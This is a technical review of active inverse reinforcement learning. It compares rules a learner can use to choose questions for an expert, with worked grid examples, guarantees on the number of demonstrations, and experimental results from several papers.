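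Newer methods avoid most of this work. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate a distribution over Q-values, the long-term values of actions. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, whereas the reverse requires solving the task. They used the method for active learning in tasks far larger than these grids, and it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.

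### A known best action that still scores highly

A high score does not always mean that the learner needs help. Bajgar and colleagues show this in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* with an example that has two states, two actions in each, and an expert with β = 2.

| | Possible rewards | Expert's chance of taking the first action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action known | First action worth 5 or 7, equally likely; second worth 1 | 0.9997 or 0.999994, equally likely | 1.0 bit |
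| Best action uncertain | Each action worth 3 with probability 0.9, otherwise 2 | 0.5 with probability 0.82; 0.88 or 0.12 with probability 0.09 each | 0.860 bits |

The learner would ask about the state with 1.0 bit, although it already knows to take the first action there. An answer could only help it estimate the size of the reward, and would barely help with that, because the expert takes the first action almost every time, whichever size the reward is.

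This calculation treats 0.9997 and 0.999994 as separate outcomes. The 2009 rule sorts probabilities into intervals, and with up to about 2,980 intervals both numbers fall into the top one, so the known state scores zero. The uncertain state keeps its 0.860 bits with three or more intervals, so the learner correctly asks about that state. Lopes and colleagues don't state how many intervals they used, but nothing suggests it was thousands.

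The problem returns with other values. If the first action is worth either 1.2 or 2 and the second is worth 1, the first is still certainly best, but the expert takes it with probability 0.60 or 0.88, respectively. With ten intervals, these two probabilities fall in different ones, so the known state scores 1 bit again.

This objection may not apply to the original rule, because the 2009 paper doesn't specify whether the policy "associated with" each sampled reward is the expert's softmax policy or the optimal one. If it is the optimal policy, an action known to be best has a probability of 1 under every reward, so the state scores zero regardless of the exact reward values. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, read the rule this way, with ties split evenly between the best actions. Two of the three original authors later defined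 policies this way too, which makes this reading more likely.

### Asking where an answer would change the plan

Cohn and colleagues had a broader objection, which applies under either reading. Some states are hard to reach, and in others a wrong action costs little. The entropy rule ignores both facts. They proposed scoring a query by how much reward the answer can be expected to gain:

expected gain = Σₐ P(expert answers a) × (value of the new plan − value of the old plan).

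For each possible answer, the learner updates its posterior as if it had received that answer and plans again. It then compares the new plan with the old one, evaluating both under the updated beliefs from its current state.

In Bajgar and colleagues' example, no answer in the known state would change the learner's plan, so the expected gain from asking there is zero. In the uncertain state, the learner has no reason to prefer either action at first. After the expert answers, the action the expert chose is worth 0.14 more on average than the other. Without asking, the learner would have picked that action half the time, so the expected gain is 0.07.

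The rule is the best possible for choosing a single question, but it ignores what the learner might ask later. Cohn and colleagues tested sequences of five questions in a 21×21 grid with regions that gave a reward or a penalty. The learner had 2,500 candidate rewards and always started in the same corner. How the rules compared depended on the discount factor γ:

| γ | Regret with the expected-gain rule |
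|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lower than with the entropy rule throughout; the entropy rule did about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | Lower than with the entropy rule after questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | Higher than with the entropy rule after questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | Lower than with the entropy rule again |

With γ = 0.2, only rewards close to the start matter, and the expected-gain rule led the learner to ask about states there. With γ = 0.999, the agent collects so much reward around the goal that briefly entering the penalty region on the way hardly matters, so the learner asked about the goal. The entropy rule made no such distinction and did better only at γ = 0.99, where neither region dominated.

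Expected gain takes much longer to compute than entropy because the learner has to make a new plan for every possible answer. In a simulated driving task, scoring one question by expected gain took about 200 times as long. When the learner had less than about three seconds to choose, it did better with the entropy rule, which let it score many more questions. A hybrid did at least as well as either rule at every time limit. It ranked 16 random questions by entropy and used the remaining time to compute the expected gain of the most promising ones.

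The expert in these tests was a program. Cohn and colleagues suggest showing a human expert each imagined traffic situation as a short video clip or an annotated picture.

### A limit on the number of questions

Neither rule had a guarantee on how many questions the learner would need. Melo and Lopes (2013) provided one in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by generalising the bisection that the entropy rule had approximated on the line. Their learner starts with a finite list of N candidate rewards. For each action in each state, it adds up the probabilities of the candidates under which that action is optimal. It then asks for the right action in the state where the leading action has the lowest total.

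Under certain conditions, the probability of settling on the wrong candidate after t answers is at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ. To bring it below δ, the learner therefore needs at most about

t = (1/λ) · ln(N/δ)

questions. The number λ depends on how often the expert errs and on how well the available questions divide the candidates. On the line of 21 positions there are 16 candidates, one for each place where the best action could switch. If the expert is right nine times in ten and the learner cautiously assumes three times in four, λ is 0.1, and 58 questions guarantee the right candidate with 95% probability. An expert who never erred could settle it in four. The logarithm makes long lists affordable, since doubling the number of candidates adds only seven questions.

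The guarantee has demanding conditions. The true reward must be on the list, and each candidate must have exactly one best action in every state. A chain of states must also connect any two states, with each step changing the best action for at most one candidate. The line meets the last condition because moving one position to the right passes only one possible switching point.

A list that allows every possible policy does not meet this condition. With four actions and 100 cells, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, and Melo and Lopes conclude that the learner then has to ask about every state. This gives a theoretical reason for the failure in the 10×10 grid in 2009.

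The learner must also overestimate how often the expert errs. If its estimate is exactly right, λ is zero and the formula gives no limit. The theorem does not cover Melo and Lopes's experiments, because they used the exact error rate.

In those experiments, the learner had 500 candidate rewards, always including the true one, and an expert who was right 90% of the time. On random tasks with ten states, the method learned slightly more accurate policies than Cohn and colleagues' rule, but the regret was about the same. On a driving task with 16,875 states, it needed about ten answers to identify the true reward. Even with an expert who never erred, it would have needed at least four, since each answer is one of five lanes and three answers can distinguish at most 125 candidates. A maze with 900 states took about 20 answers, perhaps because its only reward was at the exit and many candidates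 led to similar policies. Melo and Lopes compared their method only with other query rules, so these experiments don't show how many fewer answers it needed than random questions would.

They also let the expert state the reward of a cell instead of the right action. This helps little when rewards are sparse. If only the goal has a reward, almost every answer is zero, while the right action in any cell points towards the goal.

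### Asking where the policy might fail badly

For a robot in someone's home, an average may hide a small chance of a serious mistake. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score each state by a bad but plausible case. The learner takes the policy that is best for its most probable reward. For each reward R sampled from the posterior, it computes the regret of this policy from state s:

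V*(s) − V^π(s), with both values measured under R.

For each state, the learner takes the 95th percentile of these regrets, known in finance as the value at risk. It asks for the action in the state where this number is highest, and stops when the number falls below a chosen threshold in every state.

Suppose the expert in the six-cell grid steps down from Y, with the same three candidates for grey and β = 1. The most probable value for grey is now −5, so the learner plans the long route. If grey is worth −2, that route gets 1 less reward than the best route. The value −2 still has a probability of 0.15, so the 95th-percentile regret at Y is 1, and the learner asks at Y again.

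| Answers of "down" at Y | Probability that grey is −2 | 95th-percentile regret at Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 |

The learner stops asking after three answers, although it still gives −3.5 a probability of about a quarter. The long route is better under both remaining values, so telling them apart would not change what the learner does in this grid, though it could in another.

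The example also shows a weakness of the expert model. The calculation treats three identical answers as independent evidence, which assumes that the expert's mistakes are unrelated slips. A person who misunderstood the question would probably give the same wrong answer all three times.

Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the best possible value, so that a stopping threshold of 5% means the policy earns at least 95% of that value. This works only if the best possible value is positive. In the six-cell grid every total is negative, so the ratio would fall below the threshold immediately and the learner would stop before asking anything. A designer would have to use the plain regret or choose a different denominator.

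### Tests on grids, a highway and a table

Brown and colleagues tested action queries in 8×8 grids where each cell had 48 random features and the reward was a weighted sum of them. Their risk-aware rule reduced regret with fewer answers than the entropy rule, a result they show in curves without giving a percentage. A smaller example suggests why the rule needed fewer answers. After its first question, the entropy rule picked another cell beside a blue area that every route from that side of the grid had to cross. The risk-aware rule instead picked a cell beside a yellow area, where the choice of route could still make a difference.

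They do give one ratio, for a grid with a barrier and sparse rewards, where random queries took 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01. But this experiment followed up their tests of critique queries, in which the person judges a path the robot proposes, so the ratio may not hold for action queries.

The researchers used a keyboard to drive a car on a simulated three-lane highway. As they provided more initial demonstrations, the learner's questions shifted towards rarer situations that the demonstrations had not covered. Nobody had specified a true reward for this task, so the researchers could observe the learner's questions but could not measure regret.

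In the table-setting task, a robot had to place a vase in the centre of a table, clear of other objects, or a spoon in a bowl. For each query, the learner presented an arrangement of the table, and the expert showed where the item should go. The learner chose the arrangement by generating 50 at random and picking the one with the highest 95th-percentile placement error, measured as a distance. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller errors than choosing arrangements at random. The predicted bound also stayed above the actual worst error and tightened with each demonstration, as a stopping rule requires.

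Programs supplied those demonstrations, using rewards of the same form the learner assumed, and the researchers then checked the learned rewards on a real robot. The bound depends on the assumptions behind the posterior. If a person cared about something the features left out, such as keeping the vase away from a child's seat, every sampled reward could miss it and the robot would stop asking too soon.

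### When the costly choice comes later

High regret at a state may come from a choice the agent makes later. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states in a row. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state, so it picks at random and earns 0 on average.

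With γ = 0.9, the agent's regret is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so under the risk-aware rule it asks in the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its average regret is 10.5. A correct answer in the first state reduces this to 9.5, while one in the second reduces it to 1. Under Cohn and colleagues' rule, even an agent starting in the first state would ask about the second, since an answer in the second state reduces its regret by 9 and an answer in the first reduces it by 2.

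Bajgar and colleagues suggest fixing this by counting only the immediate regret, which is what the agent loses by taking its planned action once and acting perfectly afterwards. They still consider the risk-aware rule a strong option. In their experiments on 8×8 grids, it roughly matched their own rules, which choose questions by the information they expect from the answers, and the entropy rule did worse. Every cell had its own random reward, as in the 2009 test where choosing questions had not helped. Even if any policy is possible, some mistakes lose more reward than others, and a rule that accounts for this can still choose better questions.

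In 10×10 grids with only two possible starting cells, the risk-aware rule did worse than the best rule, which weighted each state's immediate regret by how often the agent would visit that state. With this weighting, the learner's regret reached zero within 50 questions. Without it, the rule did about as well as the risk-aware one.

### When the learner has to reach a state before asking

All of these methods assume that the learner knows the dynamics and can ask about any state. Neither is true of a robot in an unfamiliar building. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, describes an earlier method by Chernova and Veloso in which the robot asks only in states it encounters, whenever it is unsure what to do. But the robot learns to copy actions without considering the dynamics, which a learner needs to infer a reward.

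In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) show why an expert's advice can be ambiguous. Their example is an agent standing where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. The expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may prefer carrots, or the treasure may be very hard to reach. If the treasure path succeeds one time in ten and the carrot path always succeeds, the advice shows only that the carrot is worth at least a tenth as much as the treasure. The agent has to try the paths to learn how often each one succeeds.

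AceIRL estimates how wrong the reward could be for each action in each state, given what the agent has seen of the dynamics and the expert. This estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes about four times as many visits. A simple version of the algorithm treats the uncertainty as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. The full version predicts how much a planned round of exploration will reduce the uncertainty, and concentrates on policies that could still turn out to be best.

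Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows as

H⁵ · R² · S · A / ε²,

where H is the length of an episode, R the largest possible reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and ε the error allowed in the value of the resulting policy. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this limit by 32. The same limit applies to a learner that samples every state evenly with a simulator that can start anywhere, so having to travel does not worsen the guarantee.

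In practice, travelling to states took many samples. The table gives the average number of samples, over 50 runs, needed to bring regret below 40% of the worst possible. In the first two tasks, the exploring learners that made plans updated them every 50 episodes.

| Task | Even sampling with a simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple version | AceIRL, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
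| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Small grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

The full version needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration on the four paths and 51% fewer on the double chain, but five to six times as many as uniform sampling with a simulator. In the small grid, where random moves soon reach every state, planning the exploration did not help. The simple version did worse than random exploration on the four paths. The full version lost much of its advantage when it updated its plan only every 200 episodes, and then needed 16,160 samples on the four paths.

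Each sample includes an action from the expert, so a person would have to answer more than 10,000 questions to teach the four-path task. Most of the answers would be repeats, because the simulated expert's preferences never changed. The agent can learn how hard a path is without the expert, so it could explore alone first and save its questions for states where the expert's preference was still unclear. The experiments' sample counts combine exploration and questions, so they don't show how many questions the agent would still need to ask.

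## Asking for whole trajectories from chosen starting states

A driver shown a snapshot of traffic has to work out how fast each car is moving and what has just happened before naming the right action. Cui and Niekum point out that people aren't used to choosing the best action in a single state without context. In a simulator, the driver could instead drive on from that moment for ten seconds, which would give the learner an action for every state along the way.

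The learner queries the expert by choosing a starting state. The expert acts from there until the task ends or time runs out, and the learner updates its posterior with every state-action pair. An action query is the special case where the trajectory is one step long. In longer trajectories, the expert's choices and chance determine which states follow the first, so the learner has to predict the path to judge how useful a demonstration would be.

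A small study supports the idea that this is easier for people. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024), 18 people used a joystick to steer a simulated agent to a goal. Each person taught in three ways, demonstrating about the same number of steps in each. When people taught by takeover, the system rewound an attempt a few moments and asked for only the next few actions.

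| | Full demonstrations, learner chooses the start | Full demonstrations, person chooses the start | Short takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed, relative to the first column | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Mental demand, average rating | 4.6 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

The takeovers took longest partly because of the rewinding, which a question about a still picture would avoid. The agent also learned fastest from demonstrations that began in states it had chosen, but the three teaching methods used different learning algorithms, so the choice of starting states may not be the reason. The agent had access to the reward throughout, so the study is evidence about human effort, not about IRL.

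### A learner that keeps asking about jail

Kweon and colleagues proposed the first query rule for whole trajectories in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner predicts the expert's path from each possible start and adds up the entropy of the predicted action at every step:

score(s₀) = average over predicted paths of Σₜ H(action in sₜ).

The learner then requests a demonstration from the starting state with the highest score. Like action entropy for single states, this score can stay high where several actions are equally good, even if the learner has nothing left to learn there.

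Bajgar and colleagues built a 6×6 grid in which this weakness prevents all learning. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and the bottom left corner is a jail that it can never leave. Every action in jail has the same result, so a softmax expert picks each one with probability 1/5 whatever the rewards are, giving an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. The path also never ends, so the researchers had to limit its length. With a limit of 15 steps, jail scores 34.8 bits, more than any other start. The learner therefore requests a demonstration from jail, sees 15 random actions that contain no information about the rewards, and requests jail again.

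Excluding jail as a possible start would solve the problem in this grid, but the rule for choosing questions would still be flawed. In random 8×8 grids without a jail, a learner using the single-state version improved little after about 50 questions because it kept asking about states where several actions were similarly good.

Adding up scores along a path causes another problem, which Bajgar and colleagues discuss in the journal version of their paper. If the expert visits a state three times, the sum counts that state's score three times, although the learner usually learns less from the later visits than from the first. The sum also overcounts when different states provide overlapping evidence.

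### Information about the reward

Both problems disappear if the learner scores the whole path by its expected information gain (EIG), which is how much the demonstration should reduce the entropy of the posterior, on average. Bajgar and colleagues call this rule Reward-EIG:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = average of [log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀)].

The average is over rewards r from the posterior and over paths τ that a softmax expert with reward r might take from s₀. The first term is the log probability of the path if r is the true reward. The second is the log of the path's average probability over the posterior. A large difference means seeing the path would be good evidence for r. In jail, each path's probability is the same under every reward, so the difference is always zero and the learner never asks for a path starting there.

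In the six-cell grid, suppose white is worth −1, grey is equally likely to be worth −2, −3.5 or −5, and β is 1. If the expert considers only direct routes, the gains are as follows.

| Query | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| One action at X | 0.08 bits |
| One action at Y | 0.20 bits |
| A whole walk from Y | 0.24 bits |
| Two separate answers at Y | 0.35 bits |

An expert who steps down from Y soon reaches X and has to choose again between white and grey. This second choice adds only 0.04 bits, because it is fairly predictable and the expert doesn't always reach X. Two separate answers at Y give more information than the walk, even though most walks take four steps.

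*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in experiments where trajectories averaged about nine steps. The learner generally learned more from one trajectory than from one answer about a single state, but less than from nine separately chosen answers. In the jail grid, a single answer was nearly as good as a trajectory because almost all the information was in a few states.

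The better choice therefore depends on how long each kind of query takes. A driver who takes five seconds to label a snapshot needs 45 seconds for nine labels, while a nine-step drive at ten steps a second takes less than one second, plus the time to set up the scene.

The learner usually can't calculate the gain exactly, so it estimates the gain for each possible start by simulation:

1. Draw a sample of rewards from the posterior.
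2. For each reward, simulate a few paths from the start, choosing actions with the softmax.
3. Compute each path's probability under its own reward, by multiplying the probabilities of its actions.
4. Compute the path's average probability over all the sampled rewards.
5. Subtract the log of the average from the log of the path's own probability, and average the differences over all the paths.

The dynamics affect which paths the simulation produces, but the transition probabilities cancel in step 5. Bajgar and colleagues sampled 20 rewards and simulated two paths for each.

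Simulating the same number of paths from every starting state wastes effort on unpromising ones. The faster version simulates a few paths from each state, then repeatedly adds one from the state whose estimated gain plus three times its standard error is highest. Equal sampling needed about twice as many simulated paths to reach the same posterior entropy.

### Information about the learner's mistakes

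A robot can act well without knowing the reward precisely. For that case, Bajgar and colleagues set a target they call probably approximately correct (PAC), which requires the policy's regret to be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If both tolerances are 0.1, the learner must be at least 90% sure that its regret is below 0.1.

The learner could ask for the demonstration that should reduce regret most, as in Cohn and colleagues' rule for single states. Bajgar and colleagues think this would take too much computation, because the learner would have to update its posterior and plan again for every possible path.

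Measuring information about the total regret would take less computation, but it can miss serious mistakes. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth +50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is which. It takes the safe action, since a gamble would lose 25 on average. Its regret is 50 either way, so it has no uncertainty about its regret. A rule that seeks information about regret would therefore assign no value to asking, even though an answer could gain the learner 50.

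PAC-EIG avoids this by comparing the learner's action with each alternative separately. In the example, the loss relative to each risky action is either 50 or 0, so the learner has something to find out. For an alternative action a in state s, the loss is

R(s, a) = max{0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, learner's action)}.

The learner's action here is the one most likely to be optimal. PAC-EIG sorts each loss into one of three categories:

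- correct, if the loss is 0
- approximately correct, if it is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε
- not correct, if it is (1 − γ)ε or more.

The factor 1 − γ is there because small losses add up. If a policy loses at most 0.01 in every state and γ is 0.9, its total regret is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Writing C for the full pattern of categories over all states and actions, the rule is

PAC-EIG(s₀) = average of [log p(τ | C, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀)].

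Only step 3 of the sampling procedure changes. The learner groups the sampled rewards that produce the same pattern, averages each action's probability within each group, and multiplies these averages along the path.

Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG differ once the learner knows the best actions but not the exact rewards. Suppose earlier demonstrations in the six-cell grid have ruled out −2 for grey, leaving −3.5 and −5 equally likely. The long route from Y is best under both values, so PAC-EIG is zero everywhere. Reward-EIG is still 0.07 bits for an action at Y, because an expert who thinks grey is worth −5 avoids it more consistently than one who thinks it is worth −3.5. Someone studying what mice in a maze want would therefore ask for another demonstration, since their goal is to learn the reward itself. A robot that only has to cross this grid could stop asking, although the exact value of grey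 might matter on a different grid.

### A guarantee of trillions of demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues proved that a learner using PAC-EIG eventually reaches its target, even with an expert who makes mistakes. They describe this as the first such guarantee for interactive IRL with imperfect experts. The argument below uses 64 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 2 and a value of 0.1 for both tolerances.

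1. If a policy's regret is at least ε, its action in some state loses at least (1 − γ)ε, here 0.01.
2. While no policy meets the target, there is therefore a state where the learner's action has a probability of at least δ/64, or about 0.0016, of being that bad.
3. The same action has a probability of at least 1/4 of being optimal, because the learner picks the likeliest of four. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so a demonstration there provides at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats of information. A nat is about 1.44 bits.
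4. The learner starts with at most 844 nats of uncertainty about the categories, so it can't keep gaining information forever.

Dividing 844 by the minimum gain gives a limit on the expected number of demonstrations. In general, with |S| states and |A| actions, it is

4 · ln 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²),

which here comes to 2.4 × 10¹². At one demonstration per second, that would take about 75,000 years. Bajgar and colleagues give a limit in the journal version that is 16 times smaller for this example, but its proof counts two categories for each action where the rule uses three.

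Some of these demonstrations are really needed. An expert with β = 2 picks the better of two actions only 1.02 times as often as the other if their values differ by 0.01. The learner would need about 27,000 answers about that one state to tell which action is better with 95% reliability. The rest are counted only because the analysis assumes that each demonstration provides the minimum information.

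The experiments needed far fewer queries than the theorem's limit. For one 10×10 grid experiment with five actions and β = 4, the formula gives a limit of 9.1 × 10¹² queries, but the learner met the target, with both tolerances at 0.1, after about 50. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but the limit is too loose for planning how many demonstrations to collect. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the limit is tight, and they suggest that it could count only the states reachable from the starting states.

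The theorem shows that PAC-EIG can't get stuck as Kweon's rule does in jail, but random starts don't get stuck either. A random choice finds the informative state at least once in 64 tries on average, so the same reasoning gives random queries a limit 64 times as large. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much a learner saves in practice by choosing its queries. The target also concerns only the learner's own posterior, so the learner can be 90% sure of a bad policy if the prior excludes the true reward or the expert's mistakes don't follow the softmax.

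*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies another form of active IRL, in which the learner chooses among environments with different dynamics. It proves a different guarantee, that the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

### Tests in 16 random versions of each grid

Bajgar and colleagues ran tests with a simulated expert on three kinds of grid, using 16 random versions of each. In the jail grid, the goal was worth 100 and ordinary cells −1, and the learner had to infer the rewards of three types of obstacle. In the other two, every cell had its own random reward.

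| Grid | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 with jail | Whole trajectory | Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 versions; Kweon's rule learned nothing useful |
| 10×10, two possible starting cells | One action | PAC-EIG weighted by visits reached zero regret by question 50; unweighted PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and the risk-aware rule did worse |
| 8×8, any starting cell | One action | Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and the risk-aware rule did about equally well, ahead of the other rules |

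In the 10×10 grid, an agent that always starts in one of two cells may never enter much of the grid. Its overall regret is

Σₛ ν(s) · (loss from the learner's action in s),

where ν(s) is the agent's discounted visitation frequency. Weighted PAC-EIG multiplies each loss by ν(s) before sorting it into a category, so a large loss in a cell that the agent never visits counts as zero. Bajgar and colleagues prove the theorem only for the unweighted rule, though they expect most of the argument to carry over.

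In the 8×8 grids, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG did similarly well at both learning the reward and reducing regret. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that the two goals are closely related when the agent can start anywhere. The way the learner estimates PAC-EIG may also explain the similarity. The learner sorted 256 losses into categories for each of about 250 sampled rewards, so early on nearly every sample may have had its own pattern of categories. When each group of samples with the same pattern contains only one sample, the group gives the same path probabilities as that sample, so the PAC-EIG estimate equals the Reward-EIG estimate. Comparing patterns only in states near the path, as the journal version suggests for larger tasks, would make samples more likely to share a pattern.

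Most of this evidence concerns single actions. Bajgar and colleagues also tested trajectories of up to five steps in the 8×8 grids, but in those tests they compared their rules only with random starts and Kweon's rule. It is therefore unknown whether the risk-aware rule would also match their rules at choosing starts for trajectories in these grids.

### Larger problems

All these rules need a new posterior after each demonstration. Computing one took about five seconds in the jail grid and five minutes in the 10×10 grid, so a person would spend much of the session waiting. Sampling also becomes impractical in much larger tasks.

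Bajgar and colleagues avoid this sampling with Q-based Variational IRL (August 2026). Its neural network estimates a mean and standard deviation for each Q-value, along with how strongly it is correlated with other Q-values. The rewards then follow from

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average over next states s′ of the highest Q-value in s′).

Training makes the expert's recorded actions probable while keeping these rewards close to the prior. The correlations matter because the softmax depends only on differences between Q-values. A state's value may be very uncertain even when it is clear which action is best there.

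A query rule needs this uncertainty to be accurate. In 100 random 8×8 grids, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. Those of AVRIL, the closest earlier method of this kind, contained it 52% of the time, so AVRIL was badly overconfident. When Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG to choose starting states for five-step demonstrations, their method learned nearly as well as slow sampling, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries.

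They then tried Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Its state is eight numbers, such as speed and tilt, most of them continuous. The learner began with one demonstration. It then repeatedly chose a starting state from 100 candidates, and a simulated expert flew ten steps from there. Averaged over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and the risk-aware rule did substantially better than random starts. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't give a percentage.

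The candidate starting states were all ones the expert had already visited, so the learner couldn't ask about an emergency the expert had never met. The researchers also had to modify the simulator to start from any stored state, which is harder to do with a real spacecraft or robot.

The same method learned two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, from raw pixels. On Pong it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. Both methods learned from 20 complete demonstrations collected in advance, so the result shows that the posterior can be computed for large problems, but not that queries help with them.

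Bajgar and colleagues recommend training the network on the expert's data and on other experience, such as the learner's own attempts. The network learns how uncertain to be only in states that appear in its training data, so the learner can't score unfamiliar starting states well from the expert's data alone.

They also tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong β. With little data, the learner did best when it underestimated the expert's reliability, and in general a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. This matters for active learning, which starts with few demonstrations, because a learner that overestimates the expert may treat an early mistake as a preference and choose its next questions based on that error.

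## Choosing the environment in which the expert demonstrates

A learner may be unable to tell two reward functions apart in a single environment, whichever starting states it chooses. In the six-cell grid, an expert who never errs behaves the same way whether grey is worth −5 or −10. If the detour were eight white cells long instead of four, the expert would cross the grey cell at −5 and walk round it at −10.

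### Rewards that agree until the layout changes

An expert who sometimes errs reveals more about how bad grey is, but demonstrations in one environment still can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. Shaping terms depend on where each action leads, so terms that cancel in one environment may not cancel in another.

Suppose a learner correctly values white cells at −1 and grey cells at −5, but also adds 5 for pressing "down" in the top row and subtracts 5 for pressing "up" in the bottom row. In the original grid the two amounts cancel, so this reward fits the expert as well as the true one. With a wall directly below Y, pressing "down" no longer moves the agent but still earns 5, less 1 for the white cell, each time. An agent with this reward pushes against the wall forever, while an agent with the true reward walks through the grey cell to the goal.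 A change in friction can cause a similar failure. If the floor is so slippery that "up" often fails, the agent loses 5 on each failed attempt and may avoid the bottom row even when the best route runs through it.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all dynamics in a given set. To get such a reward, they let the learned reward depend only on the current state, so it cannot include a bonus for an action such as pressing "down".

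This restriction doesn't help where the expert's actions make no difference. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 whichever of its two actions it takes. The expert therefore acts at random, and would do the same if the reward in state 1 were −1. In a new environment, the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave it, and it always returns there from state 0. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the best policy stays in state 1 and collects an average discounted reward of 9.5. An agent that had learned the opposite reward would leave state 1 at every opportunity and collect 5.

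Demonstrations in a second environment can resolve this if that environment differs enough from the first. In the example, the second environment sends the agent to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability. Earlier theorems assumed that the learner knows the expert's exact policy, in which case any increase is enough. But a learner that sees only demonstrations has to estimate the policy. If the increase is one percentage point, a softmax expert with β = 1 takes that action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the opposite one. The learner needs to see more than 130,000 choices in state 0 to tell these apart with 95% reliability. If the increase is 50 points, the figures are 36% and 65%, and about 30 choices are enough.

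Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments as an angle between the sets of shaping terms that each leaves undetermined. Their upper limit on the regret in a new environment is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half this angle, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the limit. They tested this in a grid with wind, where one expert demonstrated in a north wind and another in an east wind. The stronger the wind, the more the two environments differed, and the better the learned reward worked in a south wind.

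### A different task each time

A learner that can design environments freely can find the reward by bisection. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first finds the best and worst states by having the expert choose between pairs. In every other state, it offers the expert a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. An expert who prefers to stay when the odds are even must value the state at or above the midpoint between the best and worst. Each new environment halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so about 20 environments locate the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the full range. But the learner has to see what the expert would do in all 100 states each time, about 2,000 choices in total, and the environments have to move the expert between distant states in a single step.

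The same paper tests a learner that can only move the walls of a 10×10 maze. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. In each round, the learner compared ten random mazes and picked the one expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. The learner had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error never fell below 5. These figures, too, assume that the learner sees the expert's action in every cell.

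*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an expert with fixed values who faces a series of tasks, each of which adds its own known reward. A driver's fixed values would include courtesy to pedestrians, and a task might add a reward for parking. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can vary the added reward to find out what a state is worth to the expert. For example, an expert who values a state at −0.3 and could leave for a state worth 0 will stay only if the added reward is at least 0.3.

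| Payment for staying | Expert's choice | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves | The state is worth at most 0 |
| 0.5 | Stays | It is worth at least −0.5 |
| 0.25 | Leaves | It is worth at most −0.25 |

If every state is worth between −1 and 1, seven such tasks locate all the values to within 0.01, however many states there are.

Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. In that case, it proposes a policy for each task as it comes, and the person demonstrates only if the policy loses more than some tolerance ε. Every such demonstration rules out the rewards on one side of a cut through the centre of the region that remains. With d unknown weights, Amin and colleagues proved that the person has to demonstrate at most

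2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

times. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 1,064 demonstrations. They also proved that in the worst case no method can avoid a number that grows in proportion to d.

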